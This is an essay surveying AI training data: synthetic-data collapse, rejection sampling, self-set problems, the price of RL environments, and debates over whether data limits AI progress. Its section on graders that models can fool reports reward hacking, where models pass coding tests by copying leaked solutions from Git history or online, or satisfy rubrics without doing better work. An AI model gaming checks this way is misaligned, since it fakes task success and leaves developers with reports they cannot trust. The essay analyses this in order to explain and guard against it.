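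In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, if a developer mixes real data into every round of training, the error after many rounds settles at roughly 1/(1 − p²) times what it would be with only real data, where p is the share of data that is synthetic. The error is 10% higher if 30% of the data is synthetic, 33% higher if half is, and more than five times as high if 90% is. But in the team's simulations with half the data synthetic, five rounds of mixing did worse than training on the real half alone. The safest choice in this theory would be to leave out the synthetic data, since it contains no outside information.

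Developers therefore need to know which text is human-written. Web pages collected before late 2022 were nearly all written by people and are still available, but they don't cover anything that has happened since. For newer pages, developers have to rely on detectors that make mistakes. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier research on collapse gives no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

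Synthetic text is also less likely to degrade a model if it adds information the model lacks. A developer can have a model rewrite real documents, as in the rephrasing experiments, so each round starts from human writing rather than the last round's output. They can also discard generated text that fails a check, such as code that doesn't pass its tests, so fewer errors reach the next model.

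## Can checkable tasks supply new training data?

Checking a model's output can keep errors out of a training set, and it can also produce training data that is much better than the model's average output. If a model rarely solves a problem, a developer can have it try many times and train it on the correct attempts. Researchers have also had models write the problems, and AI companies buy large numbers of practice tasks from specialist firms. All of these methods need a checker that models can't easily fool, which is much easier to build for mathematics and programming than for most other work.

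### Training on the attempts that pass

This method is called rejection sampling. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems in 3% of its attempts, and the developer samples 64 attempts per problem. The chance of at least one success on a given problem is 1 − 0.97^64, or about 86%. The developer would get around 1,920 correct solutions, covering about 860 of the problems. If the checker makes no mistakes, every solution in the new training set is correct, even though only 3% of the model's attempts were.

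Even a few checker mistakes matter when successes are rare. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the 62,080 failed attempts, about 620 bad solutions make up a quarter of the training set. If it accepts 5%, most of the training set is wrong. For problems the model solves half the time, accepting 1% of failures would make only 1% of the set wrong.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the process in a loop. They showed GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from the study of number frequencies, ten questions with written-out reasoning. The model then wrote reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out (a grocery cart). The team trained the original model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, had the improved model attempt all the questions again, and repeated these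 steps until accuracy stopped rising.

A loop like this stalls once the model solves no new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the training set. To avoid this, the team gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed the hints before training on that reasoning. Accuracy on new questions rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, or to 68.8% when the team gave no hints. GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning reached 60.0%.

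On school mathematics problems, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to only 10.7%, and hints made little difference. Hints helped much more with addition. After one round with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to learn to add numbers of one length before it could make progress on the next length.

The team already had all the questions and correct answers, so the new data consisted only of reasoning. The starting model also had to be good enough to succeed sometimes, and GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work even on arithmetic. Checking only the final answer let in some bad reasoning, since a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time. When the team made GPT-J choose its words more randomly to get more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse.

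### Problems that a model sets itself

A model can also write the problems, if something else can supply the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the programming language Python for this. A model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, the program might reverse a list and drop the first item, so that the input 3, 5, 8 gives 5, 3. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples, and Python checks each answer.

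Zhao and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning (RL) in both roles. If r is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the reward for setting it is

- 0 if r is 0 or 1
- 1 − r otherwise.

When the model attempts a problem eight times, the reward for setting that problem is 0.875 if one attempt succeeds, falling to 0.125 if seven do. The model receives no reward for setting impossible or trivial problems. As it improves, it therefore has to set harder problems to get the same reward.

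The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Across both, it averaged 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to stop improving on problems like those it practised.

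"Zero data" refers only to this last stage, since the Qwen models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions properly. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter base model scored 38.4% in mathematics after setting itself problems, close to the 37.0% that Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored without doing so.

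These systems tend to fail when the problems get worse during training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted the output of Python programs it had written. They normally kept a program only if it worked and gave the same output in two runs. With this filter, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward depended on Python's real output, because the training set filled with programs whose output could change between runs.

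The filter for invalid programs mattered more than the reward. When the researchers rewarded the model for agreeing with its own other attempts, without checking whether any of them were right, it still reached 67% accuracy with the filter. Without the filter, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let in a fifth of the invalid programs, but fell to 0.4% when it let in two-fifths.

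Even with a strict filter, the model stopped improving after about 440 training steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the problems it proposed were suitable to train on. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to generate new problems, and suggest adding problems from outside sources.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found another way that model-written problems can get worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible in the proof-checking language Lean. For each unproved theorem, one copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for another copy to practise on. When the writer's reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of the problems eventually had long conclusions made up of statements joined by "or". These problems were difficult but taught little that helped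 with the original theorems.

The team added a third copy to judge whether each problem was relevant and clearly stated. This kept the problems sensible but only slightly raised the estimated limit on the share of theorems proved, from 65.5% to 67.1%. Relating each practice problem to an unproved theorem mattered more, because without that the method did no better than ordinary RL. Of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never proved in 4 million attempts, the full method proved almost 10% in 8 million.

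After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts at each. The small model had practised specifically for these theorems, so it is not necessarily better at proving others. Still, the result shows that a developer can use computation and a reliable checker to get solutions that the model could not produce at first.

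Later methods try to choose more useful problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) notes that two problems with the same success rate can exercise different skills, so it rewards the problem-setter for problems that should help the solver do better on a fixed outside set of problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that keeping the problems varied improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.4 points on average. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that several other systems still stall or get worse over many rounds. The theorems used by Bailey and colleagues and the outside set used by *CompassPlay* both bring back some of the human guidance that self-set problems were meant to replace.

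### The price of 10,000 tasks

Developers who want a model to do office work usually need people to build the tasks. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build RL environments for an Epoch AI article. Each task in an environment consists of a prompt and a grader. For example, in a copy of a holiday-rental website, the prompt could be a request for the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and the grader would check the model's answer against the listings.

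Interviewees mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000, and said $20,000 was possible but rare. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee priced a good copy of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, at about $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, says training on a task uses about $2,400 of compute. That would pay for 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Attempts at shorter tasks would cost much less.

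One copy of a piece of software can support hundreds of tasks. The table shows the cost of 10,000 tasks if each copy supports 100.

| Cost of 10,000 tasks | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks and graders | $2 million | $20 million |
| Copies of 100 pieces of software | $2 million | $30 million |
| Compute for training | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $28 million | $74 million |

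Programming tasks often need no copied software, which lowers the range to $26–44 million. Exclusive rights to a task or environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

Large AI companies can afford this. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

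Finding people who can make good tasks in large numbers is harder. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried that contractors might have language models write the tasks for them. Another said that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful for training. Cheap tasks can also waste more money than they save. If 20% of the 10,000 tasks were broken, training on the broken ones would waste $4.8 million of compute, more than twice the cost of writing all 10,000 at the lowest price.

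More recent figures cover total spending or investment, not the price of a task. In November 2026, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, only part of it on environments. Investors are also paying to expand supply. Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

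Programming tasks are easier to produce in bulk because programmers have left a large public record of problems, solutions and tests, which few other professions have. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated process that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Developers can make more by having a model put bugs into working programs. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

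Developers also reuse successful attempts as ordinary training text. If a model made 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens at each of 10,000 tasks, and 10% succeeded, the successful attempts would average 32 per task and total 160 billion tokens. That is about half a percent of DeepSeek-V4's training set. Environments therefore add little text, but they can provide examples of skills that the web doesn't show.

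### Graders that models can fool

Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named cheating as their main concern. A model asked to fix a program could pass the tests by finding the published solution online. It could also pass them by copying the repair from a later version in Git, the software that records a program's history, if the task's builder forgot to remove that version.

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks of this kind in their Git records. The figure doesn't measure how often models used the leaks. CMLKevin and Sun, who plan to audit such environments, also say that Chinese AI companies usually assign too few people to the problem.

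Cheating can become more common during training. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and cheats successfully in another 2%. Half of the passing attempts are cheats, and training makes them more likely along with the honest ones. If cheating is easier than solving the next task, the model may come to rely on cheating. Builders therefore test a grader against many attempts and revise it repeatedly before selling the task.

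A grader can also reward poor work when the model hasn't cheated. Of the many programs that pass the same tests, some will be much harder to maintain than others. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that models trained mainly to pass simple tests write code that often causes trouble in complex software. They also argue that no simple scoring program could tell whether a model would make an effective lawyer, who has to build a convincing argument and win in court. They founded Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that a lack of better environments is the main thing holding AI back.

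For work like this, companies hire experts to write rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for legal advice might require the right precedent and a warning about the filing deadline, and another model could check for both. This is cheaper than having a lawyer read every attempt, but advice can meet both requirements and still be bad. Over thousands of training attempts, the model may learn to satisfy the rubric without improving its advice.

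### Tasks that are too hard to start

Even a perfect grader doesn't help if the model never succeeds at the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to pass a new task about 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 0.6%, and a developer would need about 23,000 attempts to have a 90% chance. At $7.50 each, those attempts would cost about $170,000 for a single task.

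The developer also may not know whether such a task is possible. One founder recommended having another expert solve it without seeing the answer. A researcher suggested buying tasks with a range of difficulties, so that as the model improves, it starts to solve some that it couldn't at first. Developers may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Another approach is to reward partial progress. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which a model sets itself long tasks made up of smaller ones, and a program checks each part separately. If a task has four independent steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. But it completes the first step once in ten attempts, so it can start learning immediately. The approach works only if a person or the model can divide the task into parts that a program can check.

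### Data better than the best human work

So far, developers have improved training data largely by drawing on what people already know or have made. They remove bad web pages, hire specialists, and build tasks from existing software. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get this way, and argues that improving data beyond it will be harder. Developers can't hire anyone to demonstrate better work than the best experts can do, so AI systems would have to produce those demonstrations themselves, using a lot of computation.

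Some of the past improvement in training methods probably came from better data. If better data gets more expensive, progress could be slower than past trends suggest. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when models pass the ceiling, because every later improvement would face the same difficulty. Data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

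Forethought's main reply to the argument is that setting a hard problem and checking the answer are often easier than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two huge primes almost instantly and check a proposed pair of factors just as quickly, but finding the primes from their product may be practically impossible. Similarly, Lean can check a proof that no mathematician could find, as it did with the Navier–Stokes result. Models can also think about a problem for a long time and then train on the best answer, which teaches them to produce work of that quality more quickly.

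The reply is strongest where the grader measures a result directly. A speed test can show that a program is faster than any a person has written. A grader that compares a financial model with an expert's version can only reward matching the expert, and might mark a better model as wrong. Checking can also take as many resources as the work itself. Researchers may have to run a proposed experiment and several alternatives to find out whether it is the best use of a laboratory's computers, and a single result could still be due to luck.

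## Is data the main bottleneck?

An input is the main bottleneck if having more of it would speed up progress more than having more of anything else. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applying this test to compute. He said that around 2011 progress depended on better ideas and he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as big, but by 2024 he knew exactly how he would use one.

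Some people who say AI is short of data mean web text for pretraining. Others mean examples and practice tasks for particular jobs, and this second shortage is mostly one of coverage.

Ten times as much web text would not help a developer who lacks the compute to train on it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute calls for at most 18 trillion tokens, and there may be about 100 trillion tokens of good public text. But Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* says developers overtrain the most advanced models by a factor of up to 100. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute would call for 180 trillion tokens. Whether web text already limits these companies therefore depends partly on how many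 tokens per parameter they use, which they don't publish.

### The case for data

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the best-known claim about web text at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. As Bell recounts in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, he said that pretraining as we know it would unquestionably end, because there is only one internet and its data isn't growing. The web does grow a little, but far more slowly than training sets had been.

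In 2025 Sutskever made a different criticism, that models generalise dramatically worse than people. According to a video summary on the transcript site Learning Library, he compared models to a student who practises contest problems for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who gets good after 100. More practice problems would help the first student, but so would a better way of learning, so weak generalisation alone doesn't make data the main bottleneck.

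In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng points out that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles to write in styles many human editors could manage. Developers have to fix such weaknesses one at a time, by preparing data for each. Ng expects this piecemeal work to take many years but to keep progress rapid, helped by the limited generalisation that models do show.

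Andrew Ho is more pessimistic. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, to start a company that sells RL datasets to AI developers. He thinks models have improved fastest where answers are easy to check, and that most of the easy gains there have already been made. In his view, reasoning alone can't reveal phenomena, and models' poor judgement about which experiments to run and which results matter holds back AI research.

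According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Ho thinks existing datasets contain very little about most economically important skills. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at only about 30% of complex analyses in bioinformatics. Recording experts solves only part of the problem, because a recording shows what an expert did but not whether a different choice would have worked better. Ho expects AI companies to need more than $100 billion of targeted data collection in the coming years.

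Will Depue (willdepue) makes the broadest claim, that pretraining and RL are already good enough to automate most knowledge work, with minimal improvements in algorithms and continued growth in compute. In his view, models still need data covering every application, workflow and unusual case. He argues that current models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at software if they had as much data on those jobs as on programming.

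willdepue estimates that AI companies already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects the figure to pass $100 billion by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year. He also argues that the last few examples can be the most valuable, because a system that does 99% of a job still needs a person and one that does all of it doesn't.

The comparison with programming is plausible but untested. Programming has more data than accounting, but it also has tests that give a model quick and fairly reliable feedback. Nobody has given a model equally good data on both jobs and compared the results.

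Some of the people who argue that a lack of data limits models also sell data, including Andrew Ho and the founder of Protege. In a16z's *The world needs an AI lab — for Data*, Protege's founder calls the lack of data perhaps the most underrated bottleneck. The founders of Mechanize make a similar claim about the environments they sell. Ho's commercial interest doesn't show that he is wrong, since he may have started his company because he already believed that data was a bottleneck.

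Anthropic, which buys training data, describes much the same weakness. Its *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. This supports Ho's description of what models do badly, but it doesn't show that more data is the best remedy.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

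Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If better algorithms account for most of the improvement, a shortage of data should matter less.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute required had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. It also found that growth in compute had contributed even more to capability than algorithmic progress had.

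Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. (This is Anson Ho of Epoch AI, not Andrew Ho.) They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k describes how much extra compute helps, and b describes the quality of the training recipe. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family used the same recipe at different sizes. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

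The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, so better recipes account for slightly more than half of the improvement. However, estimates of the yearly savings ranged from none to 50-fold, mostly because k is hard to measure.

This result is weak evidence on whether data is the bottleneck, because Ho and colleagues define a recipe as algorithms and data together. If a company improved only its training text, their method would count the gain as algorithmic progress.

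Beren thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better, which Beren attributes almost entirely to more and better-targeted data. He compares the models to two equally able children taking an exam, one raised in the jungle and the other doing much better because their parents have prepared them for it from birth.

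Beren admits that his essay offers little detailed evidence, but he proposes a test in which old and new architectures are trained on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh has since published a similar experiment. It trained architectures from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, on public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer architectures reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

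The experiment supports Beren, but the gains from newer data and newer design overlap a lot, so their contributions can't be cleanly separated. If the two gains multiplied, using the newest data and design together would give a 44-fold saving. The measured saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The choice of benchmarks also affects which data seems best. Models trained on the Pile, a collection rich in code, scientific papers and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on older text from web pages linked on Reddit. The benchmarks mostly contain multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so they may have captured little of the benefit of the Pile's variety.

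These models also used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26-operation run. Dwarkesh suggests that small models gain more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text. Many changes to model design, such as those that keep training stable, matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, so small experiments show almost none of their benefit.

The gain from data probably came from better text rather than more text. The largest runs needed about 6 billion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so even the 2019 collection, with about 9 billion, was large enough. Most of the later collections were different selections from Common Crawl. There is a limit to how much developers can improve the selection, so such gains may be hard to repeat.

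MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a third explanation, that most of the savings come from a few changes that help more as compute grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to modern transformers improved efficiency 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

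On this account, developers got much of the recent gain by using more compute with ideas they already had. The largest number is very uncertain, because it extrapolates from experiments with at most 10^18 operations to 100,000 times as much compute. The study also didn't measure the gains from data, but used an estimate from earlier research.

Epoch AI concludes that better data and growing compute both matter. Data seems to explain recent progress better, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a better way to write synthetic text could count as either better data or a better algorithm. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which needs both a training method and tasks to practise on.

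### Progress and spending since 2024

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are still improving rapidly at the skills needed for AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If running out of web text were about to stop progress, models should have improved less since Sutskever's talk.

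Reinforcement learning produced much of the progress, and it depends more on practice tasks than on new web text. But pretraining has also improved, and has not ended in the way Sutskever's remark suggested. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026.

We can't tell from OpenAI's sudden improvement whether the company found more data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with more compute than it had previously been able to use. If so, part of the improvement came from catching up.

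Progress can be rapid even when data is a bottleneck. Forethought thinks a shortage of good web text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that reinforcement learning made up for the loss.

Spending is another kind of evidence. If a billion dollars spent on data helped more than a billion spent on compute, companies should move money into data until this was no longer true. willdepue estimates that companies spend $7 billion a year on all outside data suppliers, while one projection has OpenAI alone spending $19 billion on research computing in 2026. This suggests that companies don't consider data the better purchase, at least at current prices. But it could also mean that they can't find enough good data to buy, since managing experts and checking their work is hard.

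### Data and a software intelligence explosion

Forethought's September 2026 essay is mainly about what happens after AI systems can do AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems find better ways to train AI, the resulting models are better researchers, and progress accelerates even if the number of chips grows little. Forethought argues that data shortages would slow this process but not prevent it from accelerating.

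The essay concedes that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it, which could significantly delay automation. Andrew Ho's view of 2026 is therefore compatible with Forethought's view of what comes later.

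Forethought dates the start of the explosion to the point where a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. It doesn't expect too little data to matter much after that, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Software progress also means getting the same capability from less compute and less data.

The first part of this argument is sound, but the second is weaker. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate from past gains in efficiency, and Forethought accepts that a large part of those gains may have come from better data. In that case, the trend can continue only if AI systems keep finding or making better data, which will be harder once they can no longer copy it from human experts.

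Data is also scarce for new techniques. Models work well with transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist. A human expert could learn it from a few papers, but current models need many varied examples. AI systems that match human researchers on today's techniques could therefore be worse than those researchers at techniques the systems have just invented. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

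AI systems could write the missing tutorials and examples for a new technique themselves. The EntiGraph experiment, which expanded a small set of books 350-fold, suggests that this would take little compute. If a new technique had 100 papers of 20,000 tokens each, the same expansion would give 700 million tokens, or about 0.002% of DeepSeek-V4's training set. But the model in that experiment still got many questions about the books wrong, and using a new technique well in research is harder than answering multiple-choice questions.

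Forethought's main reply is that the tax would slow every improvement in AI by about the same proportion. Suppose each improvement takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so that three in a row take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If missing data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

This depends on missing data lengthening each step by the same proportion. If it instead makes the first step 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times, every step takes 18 months and the acceleration disappears. The delay could grow like this if each technique built on several others that people had never written about. It could shrink if the new techniques included better ways to learn from a few documents. Forethought expects the delay to disappear once models can learn new ideas without a large human-written record, and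 would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, though it bases this on judgement rather than a calculation from data.

A lack of compute might matter more than a lack of data. Economists of AI measure the returns to research with a number r, where doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and Epoch AI's estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Forethought accepts that if progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve. An r of 1.5 would then fall to 0.75, too low for progress to accelerate. MIT FutureTech's results make this a serious possibility, but Forethought classes the problem as a shortage of compute, not data.

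### The search for a more data-efficient algorithm

The last part of Forethought's argument is about ordinary jobs. AI systems that had concentrated on AI research would know few details of most other work. With today's methods, companies might need millions of examples for each job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought expects the explosion to produce a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.

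Such an algorithm would have to work beyond the computer tasks on which AI systems developed it. Forethought says learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks, as when AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for a life of hunting, but people also use it to study string theory. AI companies could also test each new algorithm on unfamiliar tasks and keep only those that transferred well, which evolution could not do deliberately.

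These examples show that a learning method can work in many areas, but not that it will need little data in each. A transformer can learn from images, but it still needs a lot of them. AlphaZero learned by playing huge numbers of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear winner, which many jobs don't have. Human learning is the only one of Forethought's examples that is both general and efficient, and evolution may have prepared it in ways that are hard to reproduce.

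Forethought suggests several ways AI systems could find a more efficient algorithm. They could improve ordinary training, make better synthetic data, or improve in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does. Forethought expects that models would need a memory made of internal representations instead of words for in-context learning to replace years of experience on a job. If these approaches all failed, AI systems could search for an entirely new approach to machine learning.

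Gains in data efficiency so far are tiny compared with the gap between models and children. Forethought says it is unclear how much more data-efficient training has become, and is unsure whether training from scratch will reach the human level.

However, the algorithm may not need to learn as efficiently as a person. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. If a person takes three years to learn the job, an algorithm could need 100 times as much experience and still succeed. But many of those recordings would show the same routine tasks. They would also have the weakness that Andrew Ho describes, because they would show what people did but not what would have happened if they had acted differently, which a trainee can find out by trying it.

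Better data efficiency also can't supply information that nobody has recorded, as willdepue points out. Forethought agrees that AI systems would still need data from real workplaces. The two disagree about whether collecting it would take months or become one of the largest costs in AI.

Relying on AI systems to find the algorithm may be circular. Models are bad at choosing which research ideas to pursue, and Forethought thinks this is partly because so little data shows how to do it well. Models might therefore lack the judgement they need to find an algorithm that would let them acquire that judgement.

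They might be able to get around this by trying many ideas. A data-efficiency experiment is easy to score, because a program can train two models on the same text and compare their losses. Dwarkesh relays a similar point from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data by trial and error. But such a search would use a lot of compute, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

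Some researchers doubt that language models can make sufficiently original discoveries. In a paper described by The Decoder, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that the models are bad at inventing explanations that have no precedent in text. In 2026, AI solved very hard mathematical problems, perhaps mostly by recombining known methods. Whether recombination is enough to discover a much more data-efficient algorithm depends on whether that algorithm combines known ideas or requires a new one.

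Companies would also have to share their data. Many would refuse, because their private records give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model that only the company supplying the data can use. In competitive industries, it guesses that AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. Legal limits, opposition from employees and distrust of AI companies could all slow this down.

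Some private data may also lose its value. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that much of it comes from human work such as calling customers or conducting surveys. If AI can do that work, a competitor can recreate the data. Data on past events, such as how thousands of patients responded to a treatment, seems less likely to lose its value this way, because nobody can observe those events again.

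### Facts, definitions and forecasts

The people in this debate often disagree about different questions.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did data or algorithms produce more of the gains in large models? | Fact | A much larger version of the experiment that varied both |
| How far do skills from one job carry over to another? | Fact | Tests on jobs that developers deliberately left out of training |
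| Does better data count as algorithmic progress? | Definition | Separate figures for data, algorithms and compute |
| Does a bottleneck slow progress or stop it? | Definition | A stated estimate of the delay |
| Will AI find a far more data-efficient algorithm? | Forecast | Gains that persist in larger models and new subjects |
| Will companies share enough private data? | Forecast | Actual agreements and their terms |

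Even if nobody finds a better algorithm, AI companies could keep buying data for one job after another. At the upper end of the earlier cost estimates, 10,000 tasks and the software copies they need would cost $50 million, not counting the compute for training. At that price, the $100 billion a year that willdepue expects by 2030 would buy 20 million tasks a year, or 20,000 for each of 1,000 occupations. That many might be plenty for an occupation whose tasks are similar and have answers that a program can check, but far too few for one where every case is different and the results take years to appear.
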